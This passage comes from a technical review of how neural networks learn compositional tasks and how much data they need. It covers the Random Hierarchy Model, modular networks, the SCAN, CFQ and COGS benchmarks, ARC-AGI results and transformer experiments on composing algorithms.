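Their theorem also concerns the network that fits the training data best within the limit on K, and it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find that network. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) similarly summarises this body of theory as showing that a moderate number of examples contains enough information to reconstruct a hierarchical task, although extracting that information with standard training methods remains impractical in general. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training can do so in a particular case.

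### What gradient descent needs on a hierarchical task

Cagnetta and colleagues designed a family of artificial classification tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each task generates its inputs from the top down, like a small grammar. A class label expands into a pair of symbols, chosen from m alternative pairs that all represent that label. Each of those symbols expands into a pair of lower symbols, again with m alternatives, and so on for L levels. The experimenters draw the expansion rules at random and then keep them fixed. The network receives only the bottom row of symbols and the class label.

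A grammar with eight classes, three levels, eight symbols at each level and eight alternatives for every expansion can produce $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, different bottom rows of eight symbols. Deep networks trained by gradient descent learned tasks of this kind, reducing the error to a tenth of what guessing would give, from about $n_c m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes, $m$ the number of alternatives and $L$ the number of levels. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible rows. The formula held for convolutional networks across different numbers of classes, alternatives and levels, and multilayer perceptrons with enough layers gave similar results.

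Networks with one hidden layer did much worse. Cagnetta and colleagues tested them on two-level tasks, requiring only that the error fall to 70% of the guessing rate. Even so, the networks needed a constant and substantial fraction of all possible rows as examples. Each extra level doubles the length of the row and squares the number of possible rows, but in this example it multiplies the number of examples the deep network needs by only eight.

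The deep networks succeeded by learning which pairs are synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much a layer's response changed when they swapped every pair for another with the same meaning. With few examples, the response changed about as much as it would for an unrelated input. It stopped changing at around $n_c m^L$ examples for all levels of the hierarchy.

The number of examples needed can be explained by counting how often a given pair of symbols at a given position occurs with each class. Synonymous pairs have identical class frequencies because they come from the same higher symbol, while pairs with different meanings almost always have slightly different ones. In the example, these differences are about 35% of the average frequency. With 4,096 examples, each combination of class and pair occurs about eight times, and a count of eight also fluctuates by chance by about 35%.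 The fluctuations hide the differences when there are fewer examples, but not when there are more. In general, the differences and the fluctuations are the same size at exactly $n_c m^L$ examples.

To test this explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of the task in which every pair occurs equally often with every class. The hierarchy remained and a compact network for the task still existed, but pair frequencies no longer gave any information about the class. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible rows. The simplest case of this version is parity, the task on which Abedsoltan and colleagues' transformers failed when they saw only final answers. So ordinary training finds a hierarchy when each low-level part carries some information about the final answer, but can miss it entirely otherwise. Networks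 in the "lazy" regime, where the weights hardly move from their starting values, also failed to benefit from the hierarchy, even when their connections matched it.

Applying the same weights at every position did not reduce the number of examples needed, at least in the simplified setting that Cagnetta and colleagues could analyse, which covers one step of training. The expansion rules are the same at every position, so such a network sees several relevant pairs in each row, but averaging over positions shrinks the useful differences by the same factor as the chance fluctuations. A different method, which groups pairs by their whole pattern of class frequencies, needs fewer examples. It identifies the synonyms from about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples, or roughly 1,450 in the example. It is not known whether end-to-end training of a deep network can match that.

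Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to real photographs. If CIFAR-10 is treated as a three-level hierarchy with 5 to 15 alternatives per expansion, the formula predicts a need for roughly 1,000 to 30,000 images, comparable to what modern networks need. This is encouraging but weak support, because the numbers of levels and alternatives are guesses and the range is wide.

### Networks divided into modules

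If a task consists of small parts, it seems natural to build the network from small parts too. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, analysed how much data this saves and then tried building networks this way.

They start from a model simple enough to solve exactly. The target is a weighted sum of infinitely many random features of the input. The learner controls only the first p weights, treats the rest as zero, and picks the smallest weights that fit the n training examples as well as possible. Real networks are not linear in their weights, but this simplification often predicts their behaviour well. The model also assumes that the true weights get smaller along the list, and that they do so more slowly when the task has more input dimensions m. The share of the target that lies beyond the learner's p weights is

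$$(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}},$$

where Ω is a constant greater than 1. The reason for this choice is that describing a function over an m-dimensional space takes a number of values that grows exponentially with m. With Ω = 1.57, the value that Boopathy and colleagues fitted to their own experiments, a learner with 1,000 weights misses 6% of a two-dimensional target and 89% of a nine-dimensional one. Getting back to 6% in nine dimensions would take around $10^{70}$ weights.

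Their Theorem 1 gives the expected error on new data. For a single output and more examples than weights, it simplifies to

$$c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n-p-1},$$

where c is the error from always answering zero. The first factor is the part of the target that the learner can't represent. The second is the penalty for estimating p weights from n examples, which is about 2 when there are twice as many examples as weights. A low error therefore needs a large p, and n has to be larger still. This is how the number of dimensions drives up the number of examples.

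The modular version adds up the outputs of several small networks, each of which compresses the m inputs into b numbers, with b small, and works only with those. Boopathy and colleagues assume that the target has the same form, and they treat the output as linear in both the compression weights and the modules' own weights. The sum of the modules is then a linear model of the same kind as before, so the calculation behind Theorem 1 still applies. But each module is a function of only b numbers, so its true weights shrink as they would in a b-dimensional task, and the missing share becomes $(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-b}}$. For modules with one input and 1,000 weights, that is about 1%, whatever m is.

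This is Theorem 2, the basis for the claim that the amount of data a modular network needs is independent of the task's dimension. But the formula still depends on m, because each module must learn which combinations of the m inputs to use, and this contributes a term mb. The term cancels when there are more examples than weights, but when there are fewer it adds $mb(1-n/p)$ to the error, which grows in proportion to m. The proof also assumes that p is larger than mb, so a learner that avoids the extra term needs more than mb examples. The growth with m is therefore proportional instead of exponential, which is still a large improvement.

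A more serious limitation is that the advantage is built into the assumptions. The theorem compares a target whose weights shrink at the m-dimensional rate with one whose weights shrink at the b-dimensional rate. The evidence that an ordinary network trained on a modular task is limited to the slower rate comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to learn a sum of one-input functions, each made of sine waves running in its own random direction. They raised the number of dimensions and the number of directions together, from two to nine. Their theory matched the main trends for ordinary networks, although those networks did worse than predicted when data was scarce. The modular networks, trained in the usual way from random starting weights, needed more data than the ordinary ones. Gradient descent didn't find the right directions, even though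 the modular architecture matched the target's structure.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a learning rule that chooses each module's directions before normal training begins. For a candidate direction, the rule calculates how large the weights would have to be to fit the training outputs using that direction alone. Suppose the output depends only on the first input. Two examples can have nearly the same second input but very different outputs, and only large weights can produce such a sharp change. Along the first input, the outputs vary smoothly, so small weights are enough. The rule adjusts the direction to make the required weights as small as possible, and repeats this from a different random start for each module. Ordinary gradient descent then trains the whole network.

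With this rule, modular networks needed the fewest examples on the sine-wave task, and their directions closely matched the true ones. However, the comparison only required a test error of 1.5, and by the theory's fitted constants, always answering zero would give a lower error of about 1.15. The number of examples needed also kept growing with the dimension, contrary to the theory, and Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks in high dimensions.

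Boopathy and colleagues' second task was more realistic. Each input joins up to eight CIFAR-10 photographs end to end, and the network must name the class of every one. The ideal solution is to apply one classifier to each photograph separately, so they gave all their modules the same weights to make this possible. In one test with six photographs per input, none of the combinations of classes had appeared in training. The ordinary network classified 42.6% of photographs correctly, the modular one 45.3%, and the modular one with the learning rule 49.9%, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy was less than a percentage point higher when the test allowed familiar combinations, so the new combinations caused little of the difficulty. Even with a million training inputs, the networks had trouble learning to classify the individual photographs, and the modules helped only modestly.

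The learning rule also relies on knowledge that a learner usually lacks. Boopathy and colleagues designed the rule's measure of similarity between inputs to suit the kind of structure in each task, and they set the number of modules for the sine-wave task in proportion to the true number of parts.

### Whether every computable function qualifies

The theory applies to functions made of small parts, and Danhofer and colleagues argue that practically all real tasks involve such functions. They call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of parts that each depend on a small, fixed number of inputs, and if the number of parts grows no faster than a power of the number of inputs. They prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property.

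The proof uses the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine's memory is a row of cells, and what a cell contains after one step depends only on that cell, its neighbours and the machine's internal state. Writing out the whole memory after each step gives a grid in which every entry is a simple function of a few entries in the row above. A calculation with a moderate number of steps gives a grid of moderate size. Poggio replaces each entry with a small group of network units that computes the same function, which yields a deep network of moderate size for any efficiently computable function, at any fixed precision.

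The result is correct, but its generality limits what it can explain. It covers encrypting a string as well as sorting one. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which depends on the existence of functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If such functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume, then some moderate-sized circuits compute functions that no efficient method can reliably learn from examples, even though these functions are compositionally sparse and compact deep networks can compute them.

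The obstacle there is computation rather than a shortage of data. Consider all circuits with 100 input bits and 1,000 gates, where each gate combines two earlier bits. Choosing a gate's two sources and its operation takes about 24 bits, so about 24,000 bits specify a whole circuit. By a standard counting bound, any circuit of this size that agrees with about 336,000 random examples will, with 99% confidence, be right on at least 95% of new inputs. Those examples are a tiny fraction of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs. But finding such a circuit by brute force means searching through about $2^{24{,}000}$ candidates, and the cryptographic functions have no efficient shortcut.

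Danhofer and colleagues list several classes of compositionally sparse functions that efficient methods can learn. They also point out that the difficulty goes away if the training data includes separate examples for every part. For example, a learner that sees the inputs and outputs of a three-bit gate only has to learn the outputs for its eight possible inputs.

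## How neural networks perform on unseen combinations

The theorems above concern what a suitable learner could do with limited data. To see what trained networks do, researchers train a network on many composite tasks that together include every skill, then test it on combinations left out of training. In the string family, they might leave out every task in which sorting comes directly after reversing, while keeping many other tasks that use each operation.

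A low score on such a test could mean that the network learned the whole family badly. To check, researchers also run the experiment with the examples split at random between training and test, so that the test examples are new but the kinds of combination in them are familiar. If a network scores 98% on the random split and 15% on the held-out combinations, its problem is with recombining skills.

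Three tests of this kind, SCAN, CFQ and COGS, dominated the field for several years after 2017. Newer methods have beaten most of the original scores, which are now mainly of historical interest.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, wrote 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump opposite left after walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times, then turning left twice and jumping. Every command is either one of 102 phrases, such as "walk around left", or two such phrases joined by "and" or "after", which gives 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910.

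Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent network designs on these commands. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best design got 99.8% of the rest right.

In the new-verb test, the training set contained "jump" only as a command on its own, alongside the full range of commands for the other verbs. The network then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The best design scored 1.2%. The same test with "turn left" as the isolated command gave 90.3%, because turning left is also part of the correct answer to commands such as "walk left". That action therefore appeared in many training sequences, whereas the jump action only appeared alone. Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal states for different commands, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look", but "jump" scored no more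 than 0.15 with any other command. The network had not learned to represent "jump" like the other verbs, so what it had learned about "twice" did not carry over.

The length test trained networks on all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48. The best design scored 20.8%. Forcing it to produce an answer of the right length raised the score to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point caused many, but not all, of the errors.

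Lake and Baroni consider the objection that these results only show that training and test data should come from the same source. They answer that the training commands contain enough evidence to learn the rules, and that people apply known rules to unfamiliar cases. The evidence does seem sufficient for "twice", which the network saw with every other verb. This is less clear for "jump", since a learner that has seen the word only in isolation has little reason to treat it as a verb like "run".

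Adding composed "jump" commands to the training set helped, but slowly. The best network scored 38.3% on the remaining ones with 8 added, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32.

Final accuracy and data efficiency differ even on the random split. Lake and Baroni retrained one network on smaller shares of the commands. The last column of the table applies Abedsoltan and colleagues' counting argument to SCAN. It gives the share of two-phrase commands a learner could answer if it knew where each phrase begins and ends and stored every phrase separately for the first and second position.

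| Training commands | Network's accuracy | Counting learner |
|---|---|---|
| about 210 (1%) | 5% | 76% |
| about 420 (2%) | 54% | 97% |
| about 840 (4%) | 93% | over 99% |

The counting learner would reach 93% with about 340 commands, so the network needed roughly two and a half times as much data. The counting learner has an advantage, though, because it is given the phrase boundaries. The network still learned from a small fraction of the commands, which Lake and Baroni stress as a positive result.

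SCAN is also a narrow test. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that it does not always capture the generalisation it was meant to measure. They reversed the task, so that the network had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task.

### CFQ

Lake and Baroni chose by hand which combinations to leave out of training. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, instead measured how far the test combinations differ from the training ones. Their dataset, CFQ, pairs 239,357 questions with queries that look up the answer in a database. A program with 443 rules generated the questions, so the researchers know which rules produced each one. They call the rules atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. In a good test, they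 argue, the training and test sets have nearly the same atoms but compounds that differ as much as possible.

Let $p_k$ be the share of atom or compound k in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

$$1-\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, because Keysers and colleagues thought it mattered more whether a compound appeared in training at all than how often it did.

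Suppose questions combine two forms, "Who…?" and "Did X…?", with two verbs, "direct" and "produce". The training set has equal numbers of "Who directed…?" and "Did X produce…?", and the test set has equal numbers of the other two pairings. Each form and each verb makes up half of both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. The sets share no pairing, so the compound divergence is 1. If each test pairing instead made up 5% of the training set, and each training pairing 5% of the test set, the compound divergence would fall to 0.15, or to 0.40 with α = 0.5.

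Keysers and colleagues built splits with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. They trained a recurrent network and two kinds of transformer on about 96,000 questions. The networks scored 97–99% on a random split and 15–19% on the high-divergence splits. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and compound divergence predicted accuracy far better than differences in length did. A typical mistake was to ignore part of the question, such as "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer.

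More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much, since the networks stayed above 95% on the random split even with a tenth of the questions.

### COGS

In *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes a formula meaning that something is a cat and that it smiled. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of difference from the training set. Some test sentences use a known word in a new grammatical role. "Hedgehog" occurs in a single training sentence, as the subject, and the test uses it as an object. Other test sentences have a new structure. In training, a phrase like "on the plate" describes only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but in the test it describes subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".

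Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but 16–35% on the generalisation test, where they got almost none of the new structures right. Scores varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Raising the number of training sentences for words like "hedgehog" from 1 to 100 helped considerably, but only on the test cases that concern single words. For comparison, Kim and Linzen cite a study in which children just under three used a made-up verb in the passive after hearing eight active uses of it.

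### Better training settings

Some failures on unseen combinations came from how the models were trained and had little to do with composition. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, kept the standard transformer but changed its training. Earlier researchers had stopped training once accuracy on ordinary examples stopped improving. That accuracy gets close to 100% early, while accuracy on new combinations can keep rising long afterwards. Removing the early stop raised accuracy on the COGS benchmark from 35% to 65%.

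Another problem was how transformers track word order. They normally label each word with its absolute position in the sequence, and a network trained only on short answers learns to end its answer at the positions where training answers ended. Csordás and colleagues instead used labels based on the distance between words. They also adjusted the relative size of the word and position signals, and in some models used the same weights in every layer. The table gives their best results. PCFG is another artificial dataset, in which networks carry out operations on lists.

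| Test | Earlier score | Csordás and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands, training limit of 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50% | 85% |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72% | 96% |
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| CFQ, high-divergence splits | 19% | 20% |

At SCAN's original limit of 22 actions, rather than 26, the best score was still only 20%, the same as in 2017. The lower limit removes some combinations of phrases from training, and these account for 80% of the test commands. The changes solved the problem when the network had seen the combinations and only the length was new, but they did little for combinations it had never seen. The CFQ result also suggests this.

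On COGS, the new models scored higher with the same training data, so they also used data more efficiently. The random split would not have shown this gain, because models score close to 100% on it with both good and bad settings.

The answer format also affects scores. COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of how the formulas are written had a large effect on performance. The near-zero scores on new structures therefore understate how well networks understood the sentences, though it is hard to say by how much.

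### Step-by-step prompting

By 2022, researchers could test large language models on SCAN without training them on it. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the field, reports that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on one of SCAN's held-out splits with an ordinary prompt containing a few solved examples, and 99.7% with prompts that broke each command into steps.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that uses two prompts. The first has 8 examples of how to split a long command into short ones. For instance, "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The second has 14 examples of how to translate short commands. The model translates the short commands in order, with its earlier answers included in the input, so each translation adds only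 one small step. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) extended the method to CFQ and achieved the best result reported until then, using about 1% of the usual training data (roughly 1,000 questions).

The 22 examples are not directly comparable to the 16,990 commands in Lake and Baroni's length test, because the language model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, in which words like "twice" and "after" are common. People also wrote the decomposition into the prompts, whereas the networks of 2017 had to find it themselves.

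### Practising on invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to training a small network from scratch. They trained a standard transformer on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language. An episode might show that "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "wif" means a green circle, and then ask for the meaning of "wif fep". In ordinary training, each word has one fixed meaning, which the network can memorise. Here the meanings change from one episode to the next, so the network has to infer each word's meaning from the episode's examples and combine those meanings. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

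After this training, the network and 25 people received 14 examples of the same new language. People gave the answer that follows from the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. The two also made similar mistakes, such as translating a phrase word by word in the order given, partly because the network's practice episodes included some answers with typical human errors. Of the seven models compared, only the meta-trained network was both as systematic and as flexible as people. Devitt, writing for New York University in 2023, reported that it also beat ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the task.

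One objection is that the network had practised the kind of generalisation that the test measured, since each of the 100,000 training episodes rewarded it for applying a known function to a new word. Lake and Baroni acknowledge this. They claim that a standard network can be systematic when its training optimises for it, and the experiment supports that claim. But the skill did not extend far beyond what the network had practised. On SCAN and COGS, the method worked well when a known word appeared in a new place but failed on longer commands and new sentence structures.

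The network needed 100,000 training episodes before it could learn a language from 14 study examples, so the 14 examples are only part of the data it required. As in Baxter's analysis, the initial training is shared across every later language, so it may be worthwhile for someone who has many languages to learn. The adults in the experiment also had decades of experience with language before it began.

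### Failures in more recent models

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (October 2025) found that adding examples of simple tasks to a prompt made language models worse at composite ones. The prompts marked each operation with a symbol. An asterisk before two words meant replacing them with their opposites, and a hash after them meant swapping their order, so "* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor". The models could already name the opposite of a word, so they had the skills. The researchers found that the models chose which examples to follow mainly by matching symbols. When the composite examples used unrelated symbols, adding simple examples hardly affected the scores. The models' attention (the mechanism that decides which earlier words to draw on) was spread about equally across simple and composite examples. Writing out the intermediate steps in the composite examples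 did not reliably help, because the models could still match a skill to the wrong step. The twelve models included Llama 3.3 and two models derived from DeepSeek, all well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

Failures may also depend on which skills are combined. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model's internal representations of concepts to predict which combinations it will fail on. Language models represent many concepts as directions in the space of their internal activations. Lu and colleagues found that when two concepts' directions are close together, the concepts interfere and the model fails to combine them.

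Smolensky's scheme for John and the girl shows how this can happen. The lover role (1, 1) and the beloved role (1, −1) are at right angles, so reading out the lover gives exactly twice John's (1, 2). If the beloved role were instead (1, 0.5), which points in nearly the same direction as the lover role, the pattern for John loving the girl would be (3, 2, 1, 1.5), and reading out the lover would give (5, 2.5). This result mixes the two people, adding one and a half times the girl's numbers to twice John's.

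The Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), a Harvard research post from November, presents a way to find combinations that are difficult for a model without evaluating the model on them. This could greatly reduce the testing needed, since the number of combinations grows so quickly. It also means that the hard cases for a model need not be the ones that people find hard.

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) trained such models further on demonstrations like putting a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate. The models did well on these pairings but struggled when told to put the yellow cube on the green plate, although the demonstrations had covered both picking up the yellow cube and placing a cube on the green plate.

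Yang and colleagues trace part of this to what they call a vision shortcut. In the demonstrations, the camera image often identifies the task, so a model can learn the right movements while largely ignoring the instruction. Their method takes an image from a demonstration and changes the instruction to create a pair that nobody demonstrated. No recorded movement exists for this new pair, but the same skill was recorded in another task. The method splits the model's internal signal into one part for the skill and another for the scene. It then combines the skill part from the altered pair with the scene part from the recording, and trains the model to produce the recorded movement.

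This improved success on undemonstrated pairings for three models in two simulated benchmarks, and also on a real robot. It required labels for which skill was under way at each moment, and another AI model supplied them.

### ARC-AGI and learning from a few examples

The strongest systems of 2026 solve problems far harder than those about coloured cubes. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had settled long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Yet the same model scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, until OpenAI changed two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed its long history so that it could continue. Together, they tripled its score (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

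ARC-AGI is a series of tests devised by François Chollet. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, instead puts the solver in a game with no stated rules or goal. Vakde explains in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that ARC-AGI-1 suits research on data efficiency because it has only about 1,000 training puzzles, each with its own rule, and every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in training. The test therefore resembles the string family, in that it combines familiar parts in new ways and gives a few demonstrations to identify each combination.

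Scores have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the annual competition, which came out on 4 December. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and an October report by the news site EconoTimes.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Winning competition entry | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Winning competition entry, by Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% |
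| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | By October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, special set-up | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Winning competition entry, by Tufa Labs | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, special set-up | 100% |

The set-up is the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can remember. The choice of set-up can change an ARC-AGI-3 score by more than 37 percentage points, so two scores are comparable only if their set-ups match. The standard run cost $26,000.

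These systems learn a new rule from very few examples. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one competition entry does this. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of a language model write short programs that might transform the grids, run them, and revise the results. For ARC-AGI-3, the model tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and ruled out. It does not adjust its weights on the test games. On the public leaderboards in December 2026, the entry scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2, using four graphics processors for twelve hours, and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, using one for nine hours. Much of the work is a search for a rule that fits, as with the theorem's learner, which compares candidates against the demonstrations, and extra computation for this search can take the place of extra examples.

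However, a score depends on more data than the few grids in a puzzle. Frieder's system starts from an open language model with 176 billion parameters, already trained on vast amounts of other material. To see what a transformer can learn from the puzzles themselves, Vakde trained a small one from scratch in early 2026, without a language model or a large stock of artificial puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

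## Whether learning the parts makes the whole cheaper to learn

The tests described so far mostly measure whether a network can handle a new combination. To test whether learning the parts lowers the sample complexity of the whole, researchers train one network on the parts and the whole and another on the whole alone, then count how many examples of the whole each one needs. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, by Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, reports this experiment for four tasks.

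### Four tasks and their parts

In the main task, PEN (Pointer Execution's neighbor), the model searches a list of short codes. Given the input "ab xy cd3ef xy5rs ab4cd rs2op", it starts at the first code, ab, and outputs the code to its right, xy. It then finds the code that begins with ab, which is ab4cd, and outputs its right-hand neighbour, rs2op. Since ab4cd ends in cd, the model goes to cd3ef and outputs its neighbour, xy5rs. No code begins with ef, so the search stops with the answer "xy rs2op xy5rs".

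The neighbours also form their own chain, from xy to xy5rs to rs2op. A network that follows it produces the right codes in the wrong order. Thomm and colleagues deliberately included such traps, and their actual inputs contain dozens of codes, including more decoys.

A network that writes its answer one code at a time needs three operations for each new code. It finds the last output code in the input and steps to its left, follows the match, and steps to the right. The sub-tasks cover all three: copying a list uses the step to the right, copying it backwards uses the step to the left, and a pointer task, in which the network lists the codes along the chain, uses the matching. In a fourth, "verbose" sub-task, the network writes both the chain and the neighbours.

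The other three tasks have the same design:

- PERM asks for the chain in reverse order, with a number beside each code that depends on how many matches came before it and how many of those pointed left.
- Highest subsequence sum (HSS) asks for the largest total from a list of numbers without using two adjacent ones. For 4, 9, 6, 1, the best total so far is 4, then 9, then 10, then 10, so the answer is 10. The only sub-task is to write out these running totals and whether each used the new number.
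- Multiplication (MUL) uses numbers of several digits. Its sub-tasks are addition and multiplication by a single digit.

Thomm and colleagues ranked four hypotheses by how much data the whole task needs:

- **H1:** a small, constant number of examples, which they tested only by prompting existing language models.
- **H2:** fewer examples than the hardest sub-task.
- **H3:** fewer examples than all the sub-tasks together.
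- **H4:** more examples than all the sub-tasks together.

Among PEN's subtasks, copying took 20,000 examples in each direction, the pointer task 60,000 and the verbose task 100,000. Under H2, PEN should therefore take fewer than 100,000 examples, and under H3 fewer than 200,000.

### What the whole task cost

The model was a 150-million-parameter transformer based on the design of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, and trained from random weights. The table shows its accuracy on each whole task, with and without the sub-tasks in its training data.

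| Task | Sub-task examples | Whole-task examples | Accuracy with sub-tasks | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEN | 200,000 | 500,000 | 93% | 74% |
| PEN | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 97% | 98% |
| PERM | 230,000 | 1,000,000 | 74% | 68% |
| PERM | 230,000 | 1,500,000 | 91% | 65% |
| HSS | 25,000 | 50,000 | 85% | 84% |
| HSS | 25,000 | 200,000 | 99% | 99% |
| MUL | 200,000 | 200,000 | 65% | 56% |
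| MUL | 200,000 | 1,600,000 | 77% | 77% |

All four tasks fall under H4. After 100,000 examples of PEN, the network had learned the sub-tasks but still scored 0% on PEN itself. It needed about a million examples to reach near-perfect accuracy. Thomm and colleagues put this at roughly ten times the total for the sub-tasks, but they leave out the verbose sub-task, and including it lowers the ratio to five. HSS took eight times as many examples as its only sub-task, and accuracy on multiplication was still 77% after eight times as many examples as its sub-tasks needed in total.

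The last two columns show whether knowing the parts helped. For HSS, they differ by at most one percentage point at all four sizes tested. For PEN and PERM, the sub-tasks seem to help in the middle of the range, but learning them also takes examples. The network that scored 93% on PEN had seen 700,000 examples in all, while one trained on 750,000 examples of PEN alone scored 98%. PERM is harder to judge. Without sub-tasks, accuracy fell from 68% to 65% when the data grew by half, so results vary a good deal between runs, and each figure comes from a single run. Thomm and colleagues conclude that the sub-tasks gave no significant benefit. The evidence supports this well for HSS, but sub-tasks may still modestly reduce the number of examples needed for PERM.

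One change to the training did reduce the number of examples needed. Thomm and colleagues took a smaller network, with 28 million parameters, and added two extra losses (error measures that training tries to reduce). Halfway through its layers, the network had to predict a neighbour code from the answer. Three-quarters of the way through, it had to predict the chain code to the left of that neighbour code. It learned PEN to 98% from 300,000 examples, whereas the 150-million-parameter network scored 0% with that many. The losses are probably the cause, though the two networks also differ in size. They give training a direct signal about the intermediate steps, while the final answer gives only a weak one. Even so, 300,000 examples is more than the sub-tasks took together, so this result is also H4.

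### From the whole back to the parts

Thomm and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, taking a network that had already learned PEN and training it further on the verbose sub-task. It reached 92% with 8,000 examples and 99% with 50,000, compared with about 100,000 from scratch. A network that had already learned PERM reached 96% on the pointer task with 3,000 examples and 99% with 20,000, compared with 40,000 when the task was learned alongside the others.

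So training on the whole task does seem to help with learning the parts afterwards. Thomm and colleagues suggest that the finished solution may be partly compositional even though the learning process was not. This is an inefficient way to learn the parts, since it takes a million examples of PEN to save 50,000 of the verbose task. The effect matters more when the whole task has to be learned anyway.

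### How far the design explains the result

Thomm and colleagues counted a task as learned only at almost perfect accuracy, arguing that anything less misses part of the algorithm. At a 90% threshold, PEN would have needed about half as much training data. The traps in PEN probably also increase the amount needed, but PERM has no traps and needed no less data, so they can't be the whole explanation.

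The lack of written steps probably matters more. In PEN and HSS, the network had to produce its answer without writing down any intermediate result. The output of the verbose sub-task includes the chain as well as the neighbours, so it already contains the PEN answer, and the network learned it from 100,000 examples instead of a million. Likewise, the last running total in the HSS sub-task is the HSS answer, and the network learned that sub-task from 25,000 examples instead of 200,000. The same kind of network could therefore get the same answers from an eighth to a tenth of the data if it wrote out the steps. The experiment is strong evidence about networks that must combine skills internally, but much weaker evidence about networks that can write out their steps.

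As a benchmark for efficient learning, Thomm and colleagues wrote a program that learned PEN from a single example. The program has 121 settings with eight options each. It changes one setting at a time and keeps changes that get more of the answer right. The options include ready-made operations for matching, stepping left and stepping right, so the program only had to find their order, while the transformer had to learn the operations from strings of characters. One example can therefore contain enough information to identify the right arrangement, but "a million times less data" does not compare the two learners fairly.

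The same caution applies to the claim that a million PEN examples contain about six times as many tokens as the number of words a typical 13-year-old has heard. Each token is a single character, and a code with its space takes six tokens, so the two amounts are about the same if each code counts as a word.

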